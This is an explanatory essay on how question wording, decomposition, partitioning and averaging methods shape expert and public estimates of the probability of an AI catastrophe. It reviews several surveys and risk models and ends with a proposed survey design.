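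An AI catastrophe could resemble either of the seven-draw bets. People who judge its probability as a whole will probably estimate too high if it requires a series of individually likely steps, and too low if it could happen in any of many separate, unlikely ways. This makes it hard to settle the matter by trusting direct estimates over step-by-step ones, because the direct estimates could be wrong in either direction.

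### Naming the ways an event could happen

Listing the ways an event could happen can also raise estimates of its probability, even though the list adds no requirement. Psychologists call this unpacking. "A catastrophe caused by AI" and "a catastrophe caused by AI through a pandemic, a war, a loss of control or anything else" describe the same event, so a coherent person would give both the same probability.

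Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed an explanation of why people don't. On their account, people judge descriptions of events, and each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If F is the description in question and A is the alternative, the judged probability of F is

P(F rather than A) = s(F) / [s(F) + s(A)]

where s stands for support. Unpacking a description can increase its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes them more vivid.

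If "AI causes a catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "AI doesn't cause a catastrophe" has a support of 9, the judged probability of catastrophe is 1/10, or 10%. If naming the pandemic, the war and the loss of control raises the support for catastrophe to 2, the answer becomes 2/11, or about 18%. But a question could equally well unpack the alternative by naming slow progress, strict regulation and successful safety research. If that doubled the support for no catastrophe to 18 and left the support for catastrophe at 1, the answer would fall to 1/19, or about 5%.

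The theory also predicts that separate judgements of the parts will add up to more than a judgement of the whole. Tversky and Koehler found that this effect was stronger for probabilities than for frequencies, which fits the health survey results.

An older experiment shows that people can overlook causes a question doesn't name, even ones they know well. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) gave people fault trees, diagrams that divide the possible causes of a failure into branches, for a car that wouldn't start. When the tree named only the battery, the fuel system and the engine, car mechanics attributed 22% of failures to all other causes. When the tree split those other causes into more specific ones, such as the starting system and the ignition, the estimates for them totaled 44%.

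The survey by Clarke and colleagues has much the same form, with five scenarios and a catch-all. Its respondents estimated the total risk separately, so the list shouldn't have raised that estimate directly. But naming five scenarios may have led respondents to give a smaller share to "other", so that small share doesn't by itself show that the five scenarios cover nearly everything.

Naming separate routes doesn't always raise an estimate. Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that people gave a lower probability when asked about deaths from pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis "or any other disease" than when asked about deaths from "disease". The three named diseases aren't the first causes of death that come to mind, and they may have distracted people from cancer and heart disease. Naming the most typical causes made little difference. Naming only exotic routes to an AI disaster could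 lower estimates in the same way.

Support theory implies that the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below that. Since the theory has had trouble with even this simpler case, it can't be relied on to predict whether a list will raise or lower an estimate about AI, and the effect probably has to be measured each time.

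### The pull towards equal shares

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) suggested another possible explanation for the fault-tree results. When a question divides the future into categories, they proposed, people start by giving every category the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Their estimates therefore depend on how the questioner drew the categories, a bias Fox and Clemen called partition dependence. People who knew more about a subject were less affected, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed the bias.

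In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025), 783 people divided an imaginary $100 million among projects to reduce three existential risks. On average, they spread the money more evenly than the best strategy required. But the experiment gave them the probabilities, so it doesn't show whether people spread probabilities too evenly as well.

A simple version of Fox and Clemen's idea treats each answer as a weighted average of what the person believes and an equal share. If 30% of the weight goes to the equal share, an expert who believes that a catastrophe has a 2% chance would answer:

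| How the question divides the future | Equal share for catastrophe | Stated chance |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe or no catastrophe | 50% | 16.4% |
| Five levels of harm, with catastrophe at the top | 20% | 7.4% |
| The same, with the top level split into three | 43% | 14.3% |
| The same, with the bottom level split into three | 14% | 5.7% |

Dividing the future into more categories can raise or lower estimates, depending on how many of the categories count as catastrophe. A five-level scale would then raise estimates less than a yes-or-no question, if people start by treating yes and no as equally likely. That would fit the lower mean that AI researchers gave when they divided 100% among five long-run outcomes.

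### The 2026 Delphi study

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts for a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then revise. The experts answered three rounds of questions about 24 AI risks between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause within five years.

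The average chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming "business as usual". These are some of the highest figures, together with the answers for a world that makes practical efforts to reduce the risks:

| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
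| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the top two figures as a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions". But an outcome could count as catastrophic without killing anybody, if it caused a financial loss of more than $100 billion or an intangible harm such as a global loss of privacy, rather than more than a million deaths. Axios also said its five risks had the highest probabilities, when they had the highest average severity. Its list includes false information, at 12.8%, and leaves out AI pursuing its own goals, at about 17%.

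### From 18 risks to one total

It is tempting to combine the 18 figures into an overall chance of catastrophe. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance and they were all independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

With the higher figures where the study gives them (the five in the table and false information), the total is about 91%. If the risks instead overlapped completely, so that every catastrophe also fell under the most probable risk, the total could be as low as the largest single figure, 21.5%.

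There is another way to see how much overlap the lower total would need. Counting the remaining twelve risks at 10% each, the 18 figures add up to about 227%. That is impossible as a probability, but it makes sense as an average: out of the 18 risks, 2.27 would turn catastrophic. This holds however strongly the risks are connected. So the lower the total, the more headings each catastrophic future must fall under:

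| Chance of at least one catastrophe | Average number of the 18 headings involved |
|---|---|
| 21.5% | 10.6 |
| 45% | 5.0 |
| 76% | 3.0 |
| 91% | 2.5 |

Ten headings for a typical catastrophe may be less excessive than it sounds, because several of the study's 24 categories are general conditions, such as competition, governance failures and lack of transparency, which might play a part in almost any disaster. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI that helped somebody make a bioweapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the typical catastrophe fell under four headings, the total would be about 57%.

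Saeri and colleagues never asked the panel for a total, so none of these totals is the panel's opinion. They warn against reading the 18 figures as a high chance of at least one catastrophe, and say the outcomes are probably correlated. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) also reports their advice not to combine the figures. Even the lower limit of 21.5% is an unreliable estimate of the whole panel's view, since experts rated only the risks in their own fields. Between 34 and 163 people answered for each risk, and those who specialise in dangerous capabilities may worry about them more than their colleagues do.

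### What the five levels could have done to the answers

An expert who had no idea what to expect could assign 20% to each of the five levels of harm. The two highest figures in the study, 21.5% and 21%, are suspiciously close to 20%.

However, the experts leaned clearly towards the more serious levels instead of dividing their points equally. The study also scores each risk by average severity, from 1 for negligible harm to 5 for catastrophic harm, as set out in MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*. Equal shares would average 3.0, but dangerous capabilities scored 3.49. Without the 21.5% for catastrophe, the remaining points average 3.08, compared with 2.5 for an even spread over the four lower levels.

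It is possible to put a rough limit on the pull. If a fixed share of every answer came from the equal split, no risk could score below that share of 20%. Competition between developers scored 7% in the world with mitigations, so the share can't be more than 35%. Undoing a pull of that size gives:

| Stated chance of catastrophe | Belief behind it |
|---|---|
| 21.5% | 22.3% |
| 16.6% | 14.8% |
| 12.8% | 8.9% |
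| 10% | 4.6% |

The highest figures hardly change, because they were already close to an equal share. The figures near 10% could be about twice what the experts believe, and a risk would need a stated figure of at least 13.5% to stay above the 10% line. The headline count of 18 risks is therefore much less robust than the estimates for the most worrying ones. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to the scale could move some risks across the line.

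This calculation assumes that the pull was equally strong for every expert and every risk, which is unlikely. It also can't show that there was any pull, because a group that had thought hard about dangerous capabilities could also arrive at 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so an analyst could at least count how many people entered five equal shares. A better test would randomly assign some experts to a scale with the catastrophic level split in two.

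The definition of catastrophic harm may have had a larger effect than the number of levels. It covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to infrastructure, the environment, democracy and privacy. According to MIT FutureTech's explanation of the scale, experts were to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached. A broader event should get a higher probability, so this part of the increase is legitimate. But the table also unpacks the event into ten kinds of catastrophe, which could raise answers by more than the extra breadth justifies.

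Some of the ten entries are also much easier to meet than others. One example of catastrophic damage to infrastructure is "multiple countries without power". Spain and Portugal lost power for most of a day in April 2025. On a literal reading, a similar blackout caused by AI might count as a catastrophe, just as a million deaths would.

### Business as usual and the alternative

Both columns of the study's results are conditional estimates. One assumes business as usual, in which organisations and governments keep doing what they do now but adopt no further measures against AI risks. The other assumes "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. With pragmatic mitigations, the experts gave lower figures for all 24 risks, but every figure stayed above 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration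 of power, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

Each of the five was at 11% or 12%, so a slight pull towards 20% would have been enough to keep them above the threshold. The same pull would make mitigations look less useful than the experts think they are. With mitigations, the stated risk from dangerous capabilities falls by 44%, from 21.5% to 12%. If the pull were as large as the answers allow, undoing it would give a fall of about two-thirds, from 22.3% to 7.7%.

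Other features of the design could also have exaggerated the difference. Each expert rated both worlds, and someone who is told that the second has better protections is very unlikely to give both the same number. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

To turn the two columns into a forecast, an expert would also have to say how likely each world is. If she thought they were equally likely and the only possibilities, her overall chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities would be about 17%. Five years with no new measures at all seems unlikely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey of 2026, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on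 safety grounds by 2030.

### One question about one event

In the same LEAP survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a single question that covers some of the same ground as the Delphi study. It asked for the chance that, before the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Assuming that such an event did happen, both experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 and even odds by 2035.

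A quarter of 62% is 15.5%, so the experts' answers imply a chance of about 15% by 2031. (Multiplying medians is risky, but the individual answers would have to be strange for this to be far out.) That is lower than the Delphi figure for weapons and cyberattacks alone, although the LEAP event needs far fewer deaths:

| | Delphi study, weapons and cyberattacks | LEAP, AI-driven harm event |
|---|---|---|
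| Estimate | 21% | about 15% |
| Deadline | September 2030 | 2031 |
| Deaths needed | more than 1 million | 50 |
| Or financial damage | more than $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Or intangible harm | counts | doesn't count |
| Assumption | no new measures against AI risks | none |
| Type of average | mean | median |
| Who answered | people with expertise in that risk | a broad panel of AI experts |

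LEAP's lower death toll and slightly later deadline should make its figure higher. Most of the other differences push the Delphi figure up, and the most important may be the type of average. When AI researchers estimated the risk of extinction from AI, their mean was more than three times their median because a minority gave very high answers. If the Delphi answers are similarly skewed, the typical expert gave weapons and cyberattacks a probability well under 21%.

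Intangible harm probably matters less for weapons than for risks like concentration of power, where a catastrophe might be purely political. For weapons, the assumption of business as usual has a larger effect than intangible harm. The Delphi figure for weapons and cyberattacks is 12% with mitigations, so an unconditional estimate from the same people could easily be close to LEAP's 15%.

The panels also differ, because the Delphi study recruited people who work on AI risks and had them rate the risks they knew best. But specialists being more worried than forecasters doesn't fully explain the gap. Superforecasters usually give far lower estimates for extinction than AI experts do, yet they gave a higher estimate than the experts on the LEAP question, with answers that imply 17.5% by 2031.

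With so many differences, the comparison can't show how much the Delphi study's separate headings raised its figures. Researchers could find out by randomly dividing one panel in two. One half would estimate the chance of any AI catastrophe, and the other would estimate each of the 24 risks and then a total that allowed for overlaps.

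## Whether splitting the question improves accuracy

Dividing a panel in that way would show whether separate headings raise an estimate, but finding out which estimate is more accurate requires questions with known answers. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, put five such questions to 151 students at the Wharton School. About half of each class estimated a quantity directly, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. The others estimated its parts, including the country's population, the share of people who smoked, how many cigarettes they smoked a day and how many cigarettes make a pound. Simple arithmetic turned the parts into a total.

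One group of 50 answered all five questions, with cash prizes for accuracy. The table gives the factor by which the median answer was wrong, so 5 means the answer was either five times the true figure or a fifth of it.

| Quantity | Asked directly | Built from parts |
|---|---|---|
| Families in the United States | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| High-school dropouts in a year | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| Packs of Polaroid colour film used in a year | 10.2 | 7.0 |
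| Pounds of tobacco produced in a year | 18.0 | 7.4 |
| Postcards sent in to a radio contest | 831 | 148 |

Splitting the question helped most where the students knew least, although their split estimates about the postcards were still very inaccurate. Across all three groups, split estimates were less accurate than direct ones in only one of 13 comparisons and significantly more accurate in nine. Splitting also prevented many of the largest errors. For tobacco, 64% of direct estimates were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of split estimates.

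Splitting can help because errors in the parts partly cancel. Suppose someone is typically off by a factor of 2 on each of four parts, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The typical error in the product of the four is then a factor of about 2^√4, or 4. If all four errors go in the same direction, the error is a factor of 2⁴, or 16. A direct guess that is off by a factor of 18 is worse than either, but one that is off by a factor of 1.3 is much better.

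Splitting a question should therefore help when people know the parts much better than the whole. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reanalysed two earlier studies and found that splitting improved accuracy on nine problems where the true value was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but not on six others. In new experiments, they collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten problems, and splitting again helped with extreme and uncertain values.

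### From quantities to probabilities

Splitting the question has helped less in studies of probabilities. Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988) compared forecasts of whole events with forecasts recombined from parts, and found no clear gain from recombining. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) asked people for a range of possible values with probabilities attached, instead of a single best guess. Splitting improved neither the accuracy of these estimates nor their calibration, meaning how well the stated probabilities matched how often people were right.

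Splitting the question may help less with probabilities, because a probability can't exceed 1, whereas a guess about tobacco can be wrong by billions of pounds. But estimates of very small probabilities can still be wrong by a large factor. Someone who says 5% for an event with a one-in-a-million chance is wrong by a factor of 50,000, and the public's median estimate for human extinction changed by an even larger factor when the format changed. The chance of an AI catastrophe could well be the kind of extreme, uncertain value that splitting helps people estimate.

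The difficulty with splitting a question about AI catastrophe is that nobody knows the parts well. Armstrong and colleagues deliberately chose parts that people had fairly good general information about, such as the population of the United States. People have no comparable information about whether they could contain a power-seeking AI system.

The students' parts also made up all or nearly all of the quantity, while Carlsmith's six premises describe only one kind of catastrophe. And the errors in a chain may not cancel. If a forecaster's answers are too close to 50%, she will underestimate the probability of every likely step, and those errors will compound, which is closer to the factor-of-16 case than the factor-of-4 case.

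Splitting the question can still be useful when it doesn't improve accuracy, because it shows where people disagree, as it did with Carlsmith and the Good Judgment panel.

### Repairing answers that don't fit together

An analyst can use both a person's direct and split answers, adjusting them until they agree. Suppose a forecaster gives a 12% chance that AGI arrives and a catastrophe follows, a 4% chance of a catastrophe without AGI, and a 10% chance of a catastrophe overall. The parts add up to 16%, six points more than the overall estimate.

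Many changes would fix this. A common rule chooses the coherent set of answers that is closest to the original one, measured by adding up the squares of the changes. Here that means moving each answer by two points:

10% + 2% = 12%

This repair is certain to reduce the total squared error of the three answers, where an event counts as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The total falls by 0.0012 whether a catastrophe comes with AGI, without AGI or not at all. This is because every possible outcome is itself coherent, so moving the answers straight towards the coherent ones brings the set closer to every possible outcome.

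But the guarantee covers the three answers together, not the total that most readers care about. If no catastrophe happens, the repaired total of 12% is slightly less accurate than the original 10%. The rule also treats all three answers as equally reliable, even though the forecaster may have thought hard about one and guessed the others.

Predd and colleagues (2008) extended this method to panels in which some experts contradict themselves and others skip questions. They looked for the coherent set of forecasts closest to everyone's answers, and reported gains in accuracy on real forecasting data. Karvetski and colleagues (2013) asked people for extra, logically related judgements. They used these to make each person's answers coherent, then gave more weight to people whose original answers were more coherent. In data from two studies, this improved on a plain average by up to 30%.

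It isn't clear that forecasts of AI catastrophe would improve as much. When people answer each question separately, coherent answers are a useful sign of care, but a respondent can also use a calculator to make them coherent, as most of the Good Judgment forecasters seem to have done. A scheme that rewarded coherence would favour those forecasters over the two AI experts with mismatched totals, even though those totals may have been closer to what the experts believed.

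The guarantee that the nearest coherent set of answers will score better depends on asking about combined events, such as "AGI arrives and a catastrophe follows". Zhao and colleagues found that people badly overestimate the probability of such events. If a survey asks for conditional probabilities instead, applying the law of total probability involves multiplying some of the answers together. An analyst can still find the nearest coherent set, but it may not score better than the original answers.

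### How the method of averaging changes a chain's total

When a panel answers a chain of questions, the result also depends on how the analyst combines the members' answers. The best-known example, Bates's *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, using a version of Carlsmith's steps that assumed AGI would arrive and set no deadline. A computer then picked one person's answer for each step, possibly a different person each time, and multiplied the answers together. It repeated this 5,000 times.

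About half of the resulting totals were below 3%, while roughly one in twenty was 50% or more. Bates's headline figure of 1.6% is their geometric mean of odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and multiplying them before taking a root gives very low answers a strong pull on the result. In the discussion that followed, he also worked out the totals without mixing people's answers:

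| How the steps were combined | Geometric mean of odds | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|
| Steps drawn from different people | 1.6% | about 9.6% |
| Each person's own steps multiplied | 2.3% | 17.3% |

The highest of these figures is almost eleven times the lowest, although they all come from the same survey.

The differences come from which average is used and whether the steps are related. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and a forecaster thinks each has either a 3% or a 33% chance, with the two values equally likely. If the steps are unrelated, the four equally likely totals are 0.09%, 0.99%, 0.99% and 10.9%, and their ordinary mean is 3.2%. If the same hidden fact determines both chances, so that both are 3% or both are 33%, the mean rises to 5.5%. The geometric mean is about 1% in either case.

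Critics of the 1.6% estimate argued that someone who is unsure of a probability should use the ordinary mean. A person who gives equal weight to a 3% risk and a 33% risk faces an 18% risk, and should bet accordingly. One critic pointed out that Bates's results gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk was above 35%. Those worlds alone add at least 7.6% × 35%, or 2.7%, to the mean risk, which is more than his 1.6%.

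Bates replied that the spread matters more than any average. He compared AI to a house that has a 50% chance of catching fire each year if a bad electrician wired it, and a 1% chance otherwise. He said the owner should find out who did the wiring, not plan for a risk in between. This is good advice about what to investigate, but until the owner finds out, the chance of a fire is still the ordinary average of the two.

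Researchers who later built a computer model of Carlsmith's steps reached a similar conclusion. Starting from his 5%, they made each step more and more uncertain. The median overall probability of catastrophe fell to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly moved. But when they considered a chain in which humanity survives only if six things go right, extra uncertainty made catastrophe look more likely. They regarded the apparent change in risk as an illusion, because being less sure of the same facts can't make the world both safer and more dangerous.

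The other objection was that mixing different people's answers can create combinations that none of them believes. If one person gives 10% for all six steps and another gives 99% for all six, their own totals are one in a million and 94%, with an ordinary mean of 47%. Choosing between their answers at random for each step gives an average of only 2.6%, because most of the combinations include several 10% answers as well as several 99% answers.

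Mixing people's answers would make sense if the answers were correlated only because of temperament, with optimists giving lower estimates for everything, but it discards information if the correlation reflects a consistent view about how AI works. Bates found only modest correlations, mostly involving the difficulty of making AI safe, and accepted that mixing might have roughly halved his result.

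The case for the geometric mean is stronger when it combines different people's totals. One participant in the discussion cited two large evaluations in which it outperformed both the ordinary mean and the median. That would support the 2.3% figure more than the 1.6%. But he recommended the ordinary mean for combining models with mutually exclusive assumptions, and people with such different views of AI are arguably offering models of that kind.

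### Two models that analysts use

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, keeps each expert's answers together. It describes its approach in a paper by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. For misuse of AI, such as a cyberattack, the expected harm in a year is

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

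and the chance of success is itself a chain of steps. When the computer simulates possible totals, it takes all the values in each run from one expert.

Each estimate is also conditional on what AI can do. The analysts pick a test, rank its tasks by difficulty, and ask what would follow if a particular task were the hardest one an AI model could reliably solve. For example, an expert might estimate the chance that a criminal group with full access to such a model could develop a certain kind of malware. The analysts aim to cover about five levels of difficulty for each estimate. Experts answer alone, discuss their reasons and then revise their answers. When a company releases a new model, analysts can look up its test results instead of starting again.

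This works only if test results are a good guide to real ability, and the biosecurity forecasters described earlier may have given a written test too much weight. Murray and colleagues ask experts to infer what else a model could do if it could solve the task, which relies heavily on their judgement.

They also discuss how finely to divide a scenario. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and show where a defence would do the most good. But each division can leave out ways of succeeding that an expert would have allowed for in a broader estimate, and two experts may picture different methods at the same step. Their rules are to leave out steps that aren't necessary, avoid counting the same failure twice, and stop dividing when the choice of parts would add more error than it removes.

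More people would probably attempt an attack if it were more likely to succeed, but the simulation treats the number of attempts and the chance of success as unrelated. If AI doubled both, the harm would be four times as large.

Luca Righetti of GovAI, a research organisation, allows for this connection in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), which models attacks by individuals or very small groups. The model has six parameters: how many people have a relevant background, what share could make a virus, what share would be stopped, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to become an epidemic, and how many people would die. In one scenario, AI helps with planning and enables a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. Righetti assumes that the share of these graduates who try would double, partly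 because they would know their chances had improved. He estimates the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters then put their own numbers into the model. They saw the result their answers implied and gave an "all things considered" estimate, which could differ. After seeing a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, they could revise. Several gave estimates that differed from their implied results, though the model was a good approximation for the group as a whole. The median participant expected the annual chance to rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

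The reviewers had read Righetti's draft before answering, which he acknowledges could have anchored them to his numbers, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The exercise shows that people can work with an implied total and depart from it when they disagree. Because nobody knows the true risk, it can't show whether their final estimates were more accurate.

### Whether AI forecasters are more coherent

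Experts needed up to a month of part-time work to complete one of SaferAI's models, so Murray and colleagues also tried using a language model in their place. They gave it five invented profiles of cybersecurity experts and averaged the answers. The estimates changed sensibly when the attackers became more skilled or the defences stronger. When two tests measured similar abilities, the estimates of how much AI would help attackers differed by at most 3.6 percentage points.

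That is evidence that related conditional estimates are consistent with each other, but it doesn't show whether they fit an unconditional estimate. The check in *Latent Coherence* is designed to test that. AI forecasters are well suited to such checks because a researcher can ask each question many times, always in a fresh conversation, so the model can't adjust one answer to match another.

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, used fresh conversations to test for a different kind of inconsistency. They gave six small language models descriptions of real cases, such as a student with poor grades, and asked for the probability of an outcome, such as dropping out. Then they presented the same facts along with a decision to make, and varied the penalty for each mistake. The penalties don't affect whether the student drops out,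 but the models changed their probabilities once penalties appeared. The models also often chose actions that didn't follow from the probabilities they had just given.

Training made the models much more coherent, even on subjects it didn't cover, but it taught them to keep to their original probabilities, whether or not those were right. Yamin and colleagues note that earlier work found the most advanced models fairly coherent, so the failures may be less common in those models. Because questions about catastrophe inherently mention very high stakes, it is worth checking for these failures before relying on an AI forecaster's answer.

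### Asking about evidence as well as probability

Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), thinks that a single probability hides too much. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, asks readers to imagine a die with three visible faces, one marked with a star and two blank. The other three are hidden. There are several reasonable answers to a question about rolling a star:

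- The evidence guarantees only one star among six faces, so *Belief* in a star is 1/6.
- Up to four faces could have stars, so the *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6.
- One in three of the visible faces has a star, so someone asked for a probability might say 1/3.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance, which Lohn considers the main kind of uncertainty about AI catastrophe. He argues that a 25% estimate could come from someone who has all the relevant evidence and finds that a quarter of it points to catastrophe. It could also come from someone with almost no evidence, 0.1% for catastrophe and 0.3% against, who is ignorant about the remaining 99.6%. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence for catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is.

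Combining these answers is difficult because the result depends on what the experts' remaining uncertainty means and which rule is used. Lohn gives the example of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because each expert adds independent evidence for catastrophe and neither has any against it. If those percentages instead represent certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the combined Belief falls to about 4% under one standard rule and 3% under another. Lohn acknowledges that different rules can give strange and conflicting results. Experts who have read the same papers aren't independent, so combining their answers requires yet another rule.

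These measures would also make it harder to check for coherence. The probabilities of a star and of no star must add up to 100%, but Belief in a star (1/6) and Belief in no star (2/6) add up to only 50%. Lohn says that accuracy isn't his main reason for using Belief and Plausibility, and that they might be more or less accurate than probabilities. His two extra questions are worth asking anyway, though written answers may be more useful than numbers. The answers could show whether a forecaster's 5% reflects strong evidence of safety or a lack of evidence about anything.

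### A set of questions to use

The following questions would let a survey compare a person's direct, conditional and step-by-step answers. They need fixed definitions of AGI and of an AI catastrophe. The deadline for a catastrophe is ten years after the deadline for AGI, which leaves time for a catastrophe to happen even if AGI arrives late.

1. What is the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2060?
2. What is the chance that somebody builds AGI by 2050?
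3. Assuming that somebody builds AGI by 2050, what is the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2060?
4. Assuming that nobody builds AGI by 2050, what is the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2060?
5. Assuming that somebody builds AGI by 2050, what is the chance that people lose control of powerful AI systems by 2060?
6. Assuming that both of those things happen, what is the chance that the loss of control causes an AI catastrophe by 2060?
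7. What is the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2060 that doesn't involve all the steps in questions 2, 5 and 6?

Suppose a respondent gives a direct total of 3%, a 40% chance of AGI, a 20% risk with AGI and a 1% risk without it. Her last three answers imply a total of 8.6%. If she answers 50% and 30% to questions 5 and 6, her chain comes to 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.30, or 6%. Adding 1.5% for other routes brings it to 7.5%. Because 8.6% and 7.5% are close, the direct answer of 3% is the obvious one to recheck, although it could still be the one she believes.

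Half of the respondents should get opposite versions of questions 5 and 6, which ask how likely people are to keep control and how likely humanity is to avoid catastrophe if they don't. Subtracting those answers from 100% makes them comparable with the other half's. Carlsmith tried a similar reversal on himself, but he already knew what his numbers ought to be.

Half of the respondents, again chosen at random, should get the direct question first, and the other half should get it last. The order of the conditional questions and the chain should vary too. Respondents should not be able to return to earlier questions until the end. Those who start with the direct question haven't yet been asked to imagine AGI or read a list of steps, so their answers provide a clean comparison with the totals implied by the other group's answers.

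| Choice | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Asking for conditional chances directly, with "assuming that" | Evidence: Zhao and colleagues' participants did this better than dividing one estimate by another would have done |
| Asking for the risk both with and without AGI | Arithmetic: the implied total needs both |
| A chain of three steps | Judgement: there is no tested best length, but every extra step gives a consistent error another chance to compound |
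| Asking about other routes | Arithmetic: without them the chain gives only a lower bound |
| Reversing the chain for half of the respondents | Judgement: wording affects answers elsewhere, but nobody seems to have tried this on a panel |
| Varying the order | Indirect evidence: Koehler found that supposing something is true makes people more confident in it |
| Letting the survey do the multiplication | Indirect evidence: Armstrong and colleagues got better estimates of quantities this way |
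| Showing respondents their implied totals | Judgement: Righetti did it, but without a test of accuracy |
| Calculating each person's totals before averaging | Evidence: Bates's figures changed a great deal when he mixed people's steps |

After the last question, the survey should show all three totals side by side, without calling any of them correct, and let the respondent change any answer. The respondent in the example might raise her direct total to 8%. She might instead decide that her 40% for AGI was too high, or that she had forgotten to assume AGI when answering question 3. A box for her reasons would help distinguish these cases.

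The researchers should publish each person's first and revised answers, with names removed. Only the first answers can show how the questions affected people, since the revised ones will agree partly because respondents have seen the arithmetic. It is unknown whether the revised answers are also more accurate, but researchers could start by testing this on questions that resolve within a year.
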